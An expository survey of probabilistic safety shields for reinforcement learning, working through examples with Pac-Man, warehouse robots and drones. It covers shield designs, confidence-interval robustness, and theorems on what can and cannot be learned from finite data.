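In the arcade game Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player, who collects dots in a maze. If the ghosts move partly at random, nearly every route to the dots carries some chance of capture. A shield that rules out all risk, like the one for the cruise control, would block most useful moves. A designer can instead limit the probability of capture to, say, 0.2 per game. That limit applies to the whole game, but a shield allows or blocks one move at a time, and whether a move is acceptable depends on the risks Pac-Man takes elsewhere in the game.

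### A limit on relative risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) compares the risk of each move with that of the safest move available. Calculating these risks requires a model of the ghosts. The researchers observed each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it took each exit from a position, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was (near or far, north, south, east or west). If a ghost went north in 70 of 100 observations with Pac-Man nearby to the north, the model gives that move a probability of 0.7. Only the relative position matters, so the model also works in larger mazes.

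The maze and the ghost models form an MDP. Its states record the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is, but leave out the dots, which affect only the score. For the classic maze, this reduces the number of states from about 10^50 to about 10^12. That is still far too many to check at once, so the model checker Storm analyzes each situation separately, and only ten steps ahead.

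For each move, Storm computes the lowest probability that a ghost catches Pac-Man within ten steps, assuming that Pac-Man plays as safely as possible after the move. The shield allows the move if

δ · (risk of the move) ≤ risk of the safest move.

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows moves up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest move has a risk of 0.04, the shield allows a move with a risk of 0.07 and blocks one with a risk of 0.09. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest moves, and at δ = 0 it allows every move. The shield always allows at least one move. If Pac-Man stops making progress, the system can lower δ until progress resumes.

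Jansen and colleagues use a short horizon because errors in the learned ghost models add up over longer periods and because Pac-Man cannot avoid capture forever in many of their mazes. To save time, they calculate the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results as if captures by different ghosts were independent. For two ghosts with risks of 0.1 and 0.2, the combined risk is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.28. This method can underestimate the danger when ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor, because Pac-Man can escape either ghost alone but not both.

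### Scores in the maze and the warehouse

In the experiments, Pac-Man gained 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. A simple Q-learning agent trained for 300 games, with and without the shield.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Time to compute the shield |
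|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% | 10 min |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% | 18 min |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% | 61 min |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 h |

In the largest maze, the ghosts caught Pac-Man in practically every game, with or without the shield, which only delayed the capture. Losing a game takes 500 points off the score, so the shielded Pac-Man's average of 340 means it collected at least 84 dots per game, compared with at least 37 for the unshielded one. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to avoid being surrounded by three or four ghosts.

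They also tested the shield on a forklift robot that collects packages in a warehouse while other forklifts move around it. The most dangerous area is near the exit, where every vehicle has to deliver its load. Without a shield, the robot completed 16% of its runs and had an average score of −186. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised these figures to 31% and −28, shielding four raised them to 59% and 303, and shielding eight raised them to 71% and 420. Shielding more than eight made little difference.

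Jansen and colleagues claim in their abstract that learning needs "orders of magnitude fewer episodes" with a shield. Average results over the same 300 games are much better with the shield, but part of the gain comes from the shield protecting Pac-Man from capture, not from faster learning. The averages also don't show how many games an unshielded agent would need to catch up.

### Small risks add up

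The risk of each move is calculated as if Pac-Man will play as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield doesn't force it to. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can therefore lead to a high probability of capture.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, a May 2026 paper by Linus Heck, Filip Macák and colleagues, contains a small example that can be recast as a Pac-Man maze. Pac-Man passes two junctions and then a final passage. At each junction it can go straight on without risk or take a side tunnel with extra dots, where a ghost catches it with probability 0.1. In the final passage, a ghost catches it with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The limit on the probability of capture over the whole game is 0.2, and δ is 0.5.

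At either junction, the safest move is to go straight on, with a total risk of 0.1 from the final passage. Taking the side tunnel and then playing safely has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. That is less than twice 0.1, so the shield allows the side tunnel at both junctions. If Pac-Man takes both side tunnels, its risk from the start is

0.1 + 0.9 · (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1) = 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271,

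which is over the limit. With ten junctions, it would be 1 − 0.9^11, or about 0.69. A stricter δ doesn't solve the problem. At δ = 0.9, the shield would still allow side tunnels with a capture probability of 0.01, and fifty of those plus the final passage have a combined risk of about 0.46.

The rule can also fail on a single move. If the safest move has a risk of 0.15, then δ = 0.5 allows a move with a risk of 0.3, which exceeds the limit. If some move has no risk, the rule blocks every move with any risk, however small, for every δ above zero.

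One alternative, which Jansen and colleagues mention but don't adopt, is to calculate each move's risk assuming Pac-Man plays as dangerously as possible afterwards, and to block every move whose risk exceeds the limit. In the example, the first side tunnel then has a risk of 0.271, so the shield blocks it. The second has a risk of 0.19, so the shield allows it and the total risk stays below 0.2. But in other mazes Pac-Man could reach a position where every move's risk exceeds the limit, and the shield would leave it no move.

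### The other tunnel

A shield with memory could block the second side tunnel if Pac-Man took the first, and allow it otherwise. However, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that even perfect memory of the current run isn't enough in general.

Suppose a gate sends Pac-Man into a left or a right tunnel with probability 0.5 each. In either tunnel, Pac-Man can retreat safely or grab a bonus beside a ghost, which then always catches Pac-Man. The probability of capture must not exceed 0.5.

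| Policy | In the left tunnel | In the right tunnel | Probability of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | grab | retreat | 0.5 |
| Right only | retreat | grab | 0.5 |
| Both | grab | grab | 1 |

No shield can make every policy safe and also leave every safe policy unchanged. Such a shield would have to change "both" but not "left only" or "right only", which meet the limit. Suppose Pac-Man is in the left tunnel and about to grab the bonus. The shield's decision can depend on the run so far and the proposed move, but not on what Pac-Man would have done in the right tunnel. If the shield blocks the move, it interferes with "left only". If it allows the move, it has to block the grab in the right tunnel to prevent "both", which interferes with "right only".

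The theorem covers every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0.1, suppose Pac-Man reaches the gate with probability 0.1, is out of danger with probability 0.85, and runs straight into a ghost with probability 0.05. Grabbing the bonus in one tunnel then gives a total risk of 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.1, and grabbing it in both gives 0.15. The conflict disappears at a limit of 0, because no safe policy grabs either bonus.

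The conflict between actions a and c in Junges and colleagues' work was easier to resolve than the one between the left and right tunnels, which never occur in the same run. Actions a and c do occur in the same run, so a strategy can remember taking a when it reaches c.

### Assuming the best or the worst

A shield must therefore make an assumption about the branches that the current run doesn't enter. An *optimistic* shield assumes that Pac-Man would play as safely as possible there. In the two-junction maze, the lowest risk is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, so Pac-Man has 0.1 to spare. Each time Pac-Man doesn't make the safest choice, the shield adds the extra risk, weighted by the probability of reaching that point, to a running total. The first side tunnel adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09. The second would add 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, which is more than the spare 0.1, so the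 shield blocks it.

Pac-Man can get around this by randomizing. Suppose it tosses a fair coin at the first junction to choose between going straight on and taking the first side tunnel, and then always takes the second side tunnel. The coin toss adds 0.045. If Pac-Man went straight on, the second side tunnel adds 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.045, and if it took the first side tunnel, the second adds 0.45 · 0.09 = 0.0405. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. But the policy's true risk of capture is 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.2305. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that *some* safe policy could have made the choices in the current run.

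A *pessimistic* shield assumes that Pac-Man would play as dangerously as possible everywhere else. The worst policy in this maze has a risk of 0.271, which is 0.071 above the limit, so Pac-Man must lower the worst possible risk by 0.071 through safe choices before it may take any risk. Going straight on at the first junction lowers it by 0.081, to 0.19, and Pac-Man may then choose freely. The coin toss lowers it by only 0.0405, so the shield replaces the toss with going straight on. This shield always keeps the risk within the limit. It blocks a choice only if an unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far, but in most mazes that still allows it to block many choices.

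*Saturated* shields lie between these two. A saturated shield is safe, but would become unsafe if it allowed even one more policy. With the two tunnels, one such shield allows the grab only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third allows Pac-Man to grab the bonus with probability at most 0.3 on the left and at most 0.7 on the right, since 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.5. The paper proves that a saturated shield always exists, but gives no general algorithm for computing one. Someone also has to choose which saturated shield to use, and that choice determines which safe policies are blocked.

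### Building a shield from experience

To approach saturation, Heck, Macák and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of situations and the choices an agent proposed in them. They add each choice to the shield if even the worst policy it would then allow still meets the limit. If the log contains the left grab followed by the right grab, they add the left one and reject the right one. Reversing the order reverses the result, so an unimportant early entry can leave too little risk for a more useful one later.

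This *offline* method requires a log. An *online* version starts without one and updates the shield after each episode, using the choices the agent has just proposed. The shield therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if it allows that choice from the next episode on.

Updating the shield immediately would avoid that delay but make the shield unsafe. It would add the grab on whichever side the gate opened, and then allow it. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but it is already certain before the gate opens that Pac-Man will get its bonus and be caught. Updating between episodes avoids this because the same shield then covers both tunnels.

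The researchers tested the shields on a small corridor with a pit, a battery-management problem and two drone-delivery grids. The table shows the results for an agent that ignores safety, with a risk limit of 0.2. Each cell gives the probability of an accident, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The "relative" shield is a variant of Jansen and colleagues' rule that limits the difference between an action's risk and that of the safest action, instead of the ratio.

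| Model | States | Risk without a shield | Hard shield | Relative | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% |
| Battery | 797 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |
| Drone, smaller | 1,859 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Drone, larger | 87,000 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

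The relative shield either exceeded the limit or met it without any guarantee. In the larger drone model, it led to a lower risk than the offline shield and blocked fewer choices. But with the limit at 0.05, it had no effect on the battery agent, whose risk stayed at 0.479, while the offline shield reduced that risk to 0.050 and still allowed 85% of choices.

The pessimistic shield was safe but about as restrictive as the hard shield. With the optimistic shield, the risk on the larger drone grid reached 0.586. Shields that did not use the history did slightly better than the offline shield on the battery problem, because one log entry applied to many situations, but on the larger drone grid they were no more permissive than the hard shield.

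The offline shields used logs of a million steps, though most were close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000. The constructed shields needed less than 500 MB of memory, and even the slowest online one handled about 700 decisions per second, including simulation time. Longer episodes slow the online version down, to about 300 decisions per second for 200-step episodes in the smaller drone model. All the guarantees assume the designer knows the MDP completely.

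### Declaring the risk in advance

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a risk allowance to resolve the conflict between the two tunnels. At the gate, Pac-Man has an allowance of 0.5. Before the gate opens, it must assign each tunnel an allowance, and the two must average at most 0.5. For "left only" it assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right, and for "right only" the reverse. The policy "both" would need an allowance of 1 for each tunnel, which would average 1, so Pac-Man can't follow it.

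This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that receive only the current run and the proposed action. Here the shield also receives the allowances, which limit what Pac-Man can do in the tunnel it doesn't enter. If the agent names 0.3 for the left and 0.7 for the right, the effect is the same as using the saturated shield with those limits. The agent can learn which division earns the most reward, so the designer doesn't have to pick a saturated shield before training.

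The disadvantage is that the agent has to supply the allowances. A trained agent that outputs only moves can't use this shield unless someone retrains it or calculates the allowances from its full policy. The optimistic, pessimistic and constructed shields work with any agent.

The safety proof shows by induction that an agent with allowance q has a probability of at most q of reaching an unsafe state within n steps. This is true for n = 0 because an unsafe state always has an allowance of 1. If it is true for n steps, it is also true for n + 1. The risk over n + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the risk over the remaining n steps. Each of those risks is at most that state's allowance, and the allowances average at most q. The bound therefore holds however long the run lasts.

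The argument doesn't depend on how well the agent plays, so the limit applies during and after training, as long as the shield stays in place. It requires a finite MDP with known safety probabilities, and the lowest risk computed for the start must be within the limit. If the designer has to estimate the probabilities through trial runs, accidents can happen during those runs. Tighter risk estimates bring the reward closer to that of the best safe policy, under the further assumption that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

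Their experiments include a version of Pac-Man on a 15 × 19 grid with one ghost and a limit of 0.01 on the probability of capture per game. Even with the coins left out, there were more than 100,000 states, which their method could handle. Shielded PPO stayed within the limit throughout training in this game and in all the other tests. It learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in a grid where the agent had to cross a bridge or go around lava instead of heading straight for the goal.

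PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the limits but earned less reward than shielded PPO in every test. These limits were very strict, so the researchers also tried a limit of 0.5. CPO then found the best policy in two of the simpler tasks, but much more slowly than shielded PPO. PPO-Lagrangian still failed in both. The comparison favours the shield in one respect, because it starts with the transition probabilities, while the other two methods have to learn about danger from experience.

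A limit of 0.01 still allows about five captures on average during training, because the agent trained for 500,000 steps, or 500 full-length games. In some of Jansen and colleagues' mazes, a ghost eventually catches Pac-Man whatever Pac-Man does, so no shield could meet this limit there unless the game ended early enough.

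## Enforcing safety when the probabilities are unknown

The proofs behind the Pac-Man shields assume that the designer knows the exact probabilities of the ghosts' moves. Designers usually have to estimate these probabilities, as Jansen and colleagues did by counting each ghost's turns, and a wrong estimate can make a shield allow dangerous moves. Suppose a move's true risk is 0.15 and the limit is 0.10. In 20 trials, there is about a 40% chance of two or fewer failures, which would put the observed rate within the limit. A shield that relies on that rate would allow the move. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* notes that its shields could work with a learned model, but that proving safety would then require formal guarantees on the model's accuracy.

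### From samples to intervals

A confidence interval gives a range for the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, yields an interval that extends

√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

on either side of the observed rate. N is the number of independent samples, and δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. Suppose an action has failed in 5% of its trials, the limit is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, which means 95% confidence.

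| Samples | Failures | Half-width | Interval | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 0.061 | 0 to 0.111 | block |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.043 | 0.007 to 0.093 | allow |

The observed rate is the same in both rows, but after 500 samples the interval still includes values above 0.10. Excluding them would take about 740 samples, provided that number was fixed in advance. A robot that recalculates after every trial and stops at the first favourable result has many more chances to be wrong, so it has to divide its 5% error allowance among the checks, much as the cruise control did with its braking measurements.

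A model has many transition probabilities, and a guarantee for the whole model requires every interval to contain its true probability. The usual solution is to divide δ equally among the intervals. With 1,000 transitions, each interval gets a δ of 0.00005, and the action above needs about 2,120 samples instead of 740.

Other formulas need less data. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. After 10 failures in 200 trials, its upper end is about 0.09 at 95% confidence. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft report in *What Are the Odds?* (2024) that better intervals, together with knowledge of the MDP's structure, can reduce the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude.

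### Planning for the worst values

Replacing each probability with an interval turns the MDP into a robust MDP, whose transition probabilities may take any values in given sets. A robust plan is designed as if an adversary picks the most harmful values in those sets.

Suppose a robot's action has three possible outcomes. The last column gives the risk of an accident after each outcome.

| Outcome | Estimate | Interval | Adversary's choice | Risk afterwards |
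|---|---|---|---|---|
| crash | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| ditch | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| clear road | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.79 | 0.71 | 0 |

The adversary starts with the lower end of every interval, which adds up to 0.88. It then assigns the remaining 0.12 to the worst outcomes first. It adds 0.08 to the crash, which brings the crash to its upper end, and the other 0.04 to the ditch. The action's worst-case risk is 0.09 + 0.20 · 0.2 = 0.13, while the estimates give 0.05 + 0.20 · 0.2 = 0.09. With a limit of 0.10, a shield based on the estimates allows the action, but a robust shield blocks it.

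Repeating this calculation over all states gives an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk, provided every interval contains the true probability. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) compared robust policies with policies based on a single estimate of each probability in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. The policies based on single estimates were especially likely to perform worse on the true MDP than their model predicted. The robust policies generally did at least as well as predicted, with some exceptions.

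These methods usually assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, because no number of samples can prove that an outcome that never occurred is impossible. A related theorem shows that no learner can guarantee some temporal requirements from finite data. If the designer instead knows a minimum probability for every possible transition, samples can rule out further outcomes. Suppose this minimum is 0.05, and an action has led to two outcomes whose probability intervals have lower bounds of 0.60 and 0.36. At most 0.04 remains for any other outcome, which is below the minimum, so a third outcome is impossible.

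### Where the data come from

Three papers use intervals to build shields. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses records of past runs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses samples from a simulator. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with no data and updates the shield as the agent learns. All three methods need correct labels for the unsafe states, but none needs a safe starting policy.

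| Method | What the designer must know | Data used in the tests | Guarantee while gathering data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galesloot and colleagues | possible transitions | fixed sets of records, in a range of sizes | none |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | possible transitions, or a minimum probability | 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state | none |
| Brorholt and colleagues | possible transitions | all training episodes, with an update every 1,000 | none, only test results |

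### Sampling a simulator first

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues adapt the risk-allowance shield from the Pac-Man case. The agent's allowances for the next states must now average no more than its current allowance, even under the worst probabilities the intervals permit. If the robot in the example above assigns allowances of 1 to the crash, 0.2 to the ditch and 0 to the clear road, it needs a current allowance of at least 0.13 to take the action.

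The paper proves that the shield is sound and approximately optimal. Soundness means that every policy the shield permits meets the risk limit for every choice of probabilities in the robust MDP. Optimality means that for every policy safe in this sense, the shield permits one that earns at least as much reward. As with the original shield, tighter risk estimates reduce the approximation error.

An optimal shield can still block safe actions. After 500 samples, the action with an observed failure rate of 0.05 may have a true rate within the limit, but no policy that depends on it counts as safe until more data narrow the interval. As the number of samples grows, the robust MDP approaches the true one and these unnecessary blocks disappear.

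To build the shield, the researchers sample every action in every state, compute Clopper-Pearson intervals with 95% confidence for the whole model, and calculate the worst-case risks. The agent starts learning only after the shield is built. The guarantee covers the agent's training and later use, but not the sampling, which has to include dangerous actions. The guarantee also applies only to the simulator's probabilities. If the simulator differs from the real environment, more samples make the estimates of its probabilities more precise but don't correct the difference.

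The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a small Pac-Man maze. In one version of the grid, an agent that steps on a bomb must reach a medic's square within ten steps and also be on a medic's square one step later. The probability of always obeying this rule must be at least 0.99. In Pac-Man, leaving out the coins reduced the model to 4,624 states. Even so, if Pac-Man has four moves in each state, sampling each move 20,000 times in every state takes about 370 million samples.

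The robust shields met the required probabilities in the tests. Shields based on single estimates often failed with small and moderate samples, although their agents often earned high rewards. In a version of Pac-Man where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction, too little data made the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit.

These results are weak evidence that the policies meet strict limits, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. In the ordinary Pac-Man maze, the limit on the probability of capture was 0.05, but a policy with twice that risk would still have about a 21% chance of avoiding capture in all 15 episodes. The claim of safety therefore depends mainly on the proof, which allows a 5% chance that the intervals miss the true probabilities. If they do, the risk may be too high in every game the agent plays. Before sampling, the proof only bounds the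 overall probability of capture in a game at 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.05, or about 0.098.

### Learning from old records

Sometimes an agent can't practise, and its designers have only records from an existing policy. Safe policy improvement, an established approach, uses these records to look for a policy that probably performs no worse than the old one. Where the records contain too few examples of an action, one common algorithm copies the old policy's probability of choosing it. "Safe" here refers to performance, so the copied behaviour may still be dangerous.

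Galesloot and colleagues use the records to compute Hoeffding intervals with 90% confidence for the whole model. Their shield allows an action if, even under the worst probabilities in these intervals, the agent can have a high enough probability of reaching its target without an accident. They also remove blocked actions from the old policy and divide the probability of those actions equally among the remaining ones. If the old policy chooses a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield blocks c, the new probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

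The guarantee applies to each action separately and does not account for risks the agent has already taken, so small risks can add up, as they did in Pac-Man's side tunnels.

The researchers repeated each of four tests 1,000 times. With few records, the shielded policies generally performed better, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. On a slippery frozen lake, the shielded policies avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal, while the unshielded policies did neither. In a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and 117,649 states, even the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the unshielded average at every dataset size.

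The Pac-Man shield had a risk threshold of 0.01, which is very hard to meet with Hoeffding intervals. If the 10% chance of error is split evenly across a million transitions, an action that can lead straight into a ghost needs about 84,000 records without a capture before its interval's upper end falls to 0.01. When no action meets the threshold, the shield allows those closest to it, and the guarantee no longer applies. The good Pac-Man results are therefore probably due more to this fallback than to the guarantee.

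More data sometimes made the shielded version of the old policy perform worse. As the intervals narrowed, more actions passed the fixed threshold, and the old policy used some of them badly.

### Updating the shield during training

Brorholt and colleagues address the case where the agent has to collect its data in the real environment. Their shield allows an action if the worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 0.05, assuming the agent makes the safest possible choices after that action. If no action meets this limit, the shield allows those whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest.

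A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. The shield blocks an action because the action's interval is wide, and the interval stays wide because the agent never tries the action. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its moves and choose at random from all actions. When they restricted these random moves to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. But every unshielded move can cause an accident, so the method can't guarantee safety during training.

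The default intervals, which come from Suilen and colleagues, also have no stated confidence level, so nobody can say how likely they are to be wrong. Each starts out almost as wide as 0 to 1 and is weighted as if it were based on 5 to 10 earlier observations. If an action then fails 25 times in 500 trials, its interval narrows to about 0.049 to 0.069, while the Hoeffding interval for the same data extends up to 0.111. The default intervals therefore let the agent use an action much sooner.

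In most environments, the agent had about as many accidents during training as one whose shield used the true probabilities. With the default intervals, one or two updates (1,000 to 2,000 episodes) were usually enough for some action to pass the 0.05 threshold. The exception was an environment where an aircraft had to avoid another with random changes in altitude. The final policy there was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, so the 0.05 threshold does not limit the risk of a whole episode.

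A robust shield can lead to a more dangerous policy than an optimistic shield, which assumes the best values in each interval. In the aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often. This narrowed the intervals for that route, which then looked safer than better routes the agent had hardly tried.

The length of the lookahead also had a large effect. The table shows the final policy's reward and its share of unsafe episodes in two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one. In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well.

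| Steps ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57, 40.1% | 24.61, 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57, 40.1% | 13.55, 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12, 0.0% | 8.27, 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12, 0.0% | 1.24, 1.5% |

### Errors that the intervals miss

An interval accounts for chance variation in the samples, but not for a model that leaves out something important. Suppose the robot's action fails 2% of the time on a dry floor and 32% of the time on a wet one, and the floor is wet on one day in ten. The average failure rate is 0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.32 = 0.05. If the model doesn't record whether the floor is wet, 1,000 samples spread over many days give the same interval as before, 0.007 to 0.093, and the shield allows the action even on wet days, when its risk is more than three times the limit. Further samples only narrow the interval around 0.05.

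A related problem arises when an agent can't observe the full state and its shield relies on a partial model. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, warn that the agent may violate its safety requirement if the model's transitions differ from those that are possible in the real environment.

Wrong labels for unsafe states are just as hard to detect from transition counts. If an action leads to a labelled hazard with probability 0.03 and to an unlabelled one with probability 0.12, the shield calculates a risk of 0.03 when the true risk is 0.15. The samples may show exactly how often the robot enters the unlabelled hazard without showing that it is dangerous. None of the three papers tests its shield with wrong labels.

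Suilen and colleagues write that guarantees based on Hoeffding's inequality "lose all meaning" after the environment changes. Suppose the action's failure rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 after 1,000 samples, and the robot then takes 100 more. The combined data contain about 70 failures in 1,100 trials, a rate of 0.064. The 95% Hoeffding interval ends at 0.105, so it excludes the new rate. This happens because the inequality assumes that all the samples come from the same distribution.

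Their own intervals can adapt if the designer limits the weight of old data. If the first 1,000 samples count as only 100, the combined estimate is (5 + 20)/200 = 0.125, which is closer to the new rate. To test this, the researchers swapped the probabilities of two actions partway through learning, so that the best action became the wrong one. Of the methods tested, only these intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the change, and a lower limit on old data made them adapt faster. However, the test measured performance, and an agent can have accidents before it adapts.

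In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) report that their shield, which enforces a hard requirement, handled differences between simulation and reality without further training. Their experiments used grid worlds. Even a hard guarantee can fail if a previously impossible transition into an unsafe state becomes possible.

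## Two environments a learner cannot tell apart

In many of the earlier cases, the agent learned from a cost that omitted the safety requirement or weighted it wrongly. One remedy is to train the agent to maximise the probability of satisfying the temporal-logic formula itself. Researchers have found rewards that achieve this in the limit. But even for a formula as simple as "never reach q", no learner can guarantee from finite data that its policy is close to optimal, unless it knows something about the environment in advance.

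### From a formula to a reward

Suppose a patrol robot must always avoid a square q and visit a square g again and again, which in LTL is (G not q) and (G F g). A monitor like the one for the wet-paint rule isn't enough, because no finite record can show that a robot visits g infinitely often. The standard tool is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Three states are enough for the patrol robot. The automaton moves to "visited", its only accepting state, whenever the robot is on g, and to "waiting" when the robot is on any other square except q. If the robot enters q, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there.

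Some formulas need an automaton that guesses. For F G *up* (swing a pendulum up and hold it there), it has to guess the moment from which the pendulum will stay up. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses automata that make one such guess and are deterministic afterwards. The guess becomes an extra action, and the agent learns when to take it. These automata can express all ω-regular requirements, including every LTL formula.

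The designer then forms the product of the automaton and the MDP, as with the wet-paint monitor. If the MDP is known, a model checker can look for regions of the product where the robot can stay forever and keep returning to an accepting state. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching such a region. A learner that doesn't know the transitions can't compute these regions, so it needs a reward that leads it to them.

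The simplest reward is 1 for every visit to an accepting state. The trouble, as Hahn and colleagues point out, is that the formula doesn't depend on how frequent the visits are, only on whether they continue forever. Here are three hypothetical policies for the patrol robot:

- **Steady:** it is on g at every tenth step and never enters q.
- **Gamble:** it enters q at once with probability 0.5, and otherwise is on g at every step.
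- **Reckless:** it is on g at every step, but after each visit it slips into q with probability 0.0001.

| Policy | Probability of satisfying the formula | Discounted number of visits, γ = 0.99 | Hahn score, λ = 0.99 | Hahn score, λ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 10.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reckless | 0 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Counting visits ranks the policies in exactly the wrong order. In the scheme of Hahn and colleagues, each visit to an accepting state instead ends the run with probability 1 − λ, and the only reward is 1, given when a run ends this way. A robot that keeps returning to g forever collects the reward with probability 1, however rare its visits are. The last two columns show the probability of collecting the reward.

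At λ = 0.99 the steady policy has the highest score, but if its route were blocked, the learner would prefer the reckless policy to the gamble. To prefer the gamble, it would need a λ above roughly 0.9999. If the chance of slipping were one in a million, that threshold would rise to roughly 0.999999. As λ approaches 1, the best achievable score approaches the maximum probability of satisfying the formula. Each finite MDP also has a threshold below 1 such that, for any λ at or above it, every policy with the best score maximises that probability. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) say the main drawback is that this threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. In practice, people pick a large default value and hope it is large enough.

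A large λ also delays the reward. At λ = 0.99999, the steady robot visits g 100,000 times on average before it receives any reward, which takes about a million steps. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) uses a form of discounting to avoid this delay. For example, giving the agent a reward of 1 − λ at every accepting visit and multiplying all later rewards by λ produces the same expected total without the random ending. The agent gets feedback much sooner, but λ still has to be large enough for the environment.

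### Two levers

Yang and colleagues prove that no fixed amount of data is enough to learn the transition probabilities so well that the choice of λ doesn't matter. Their proof uses a pair of MDPs that differ only in which action is dangerous. Suppose a robot stands in front of two levers and must pull one at every step. With probability 1 − p, nothing happens. Otherwise the robot moves to a harmless state h or to the forbidden state q, and stays there for good.

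| | Lever 1 leads to | Lever 2 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | h | q |
| Second environment | q | h |

The requirement is "never reach q". In either environment, a robot that always pulls the correct lever satisfies this requirement with probability 1, while a robot that always pulls the wrong lever eventually reaches q with probability 1, however small p is.

Until a lever has an effect, both environments produce identical data. After N pulls, the robot has seen an effect with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and N is 100,000, that is about 9.5%, so in more than 90% of training runs nothing has happened. In those runs, the robot can only guess. If it pulls lever 1 with probability x at each step, it avoids q with probability x in the first environment and 1 − x in the second. The highest probability of avoiding q that it can guarantee in both environments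 is 0.5, which it achieves by tossing a fair coin to choose the lever.

More data helps for any particular p. Yang and colleagues show that a learner needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p) samples to keep its probability of failure at or below δ. For δ = 0.05, that is about 2.3 million when p is one in a million and 2.3 billion when p is one in a billion. But the learner doesn't know p, so it can't tell whether 100,000 uneventful pulls are enough to draw a conclusion. A simulator that lets it try any action in any state doesn't help, because the only informative event still has probability p per try.

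### Formulas with a deadline

The general theorem uses a standard definition of successful learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC). For any chosen ε and δ, the learner must return a policy within ε of the best achievable probability of satisfaction, and must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It can't depend on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps always decides whether a run satisfies it. "Never reach q" and "eventually reach h" both fail this test, and so does the patrol robot's formula. (In the lever example, let h count as g. The robot then satisfies the patrol formula exactly when it reaches h.)

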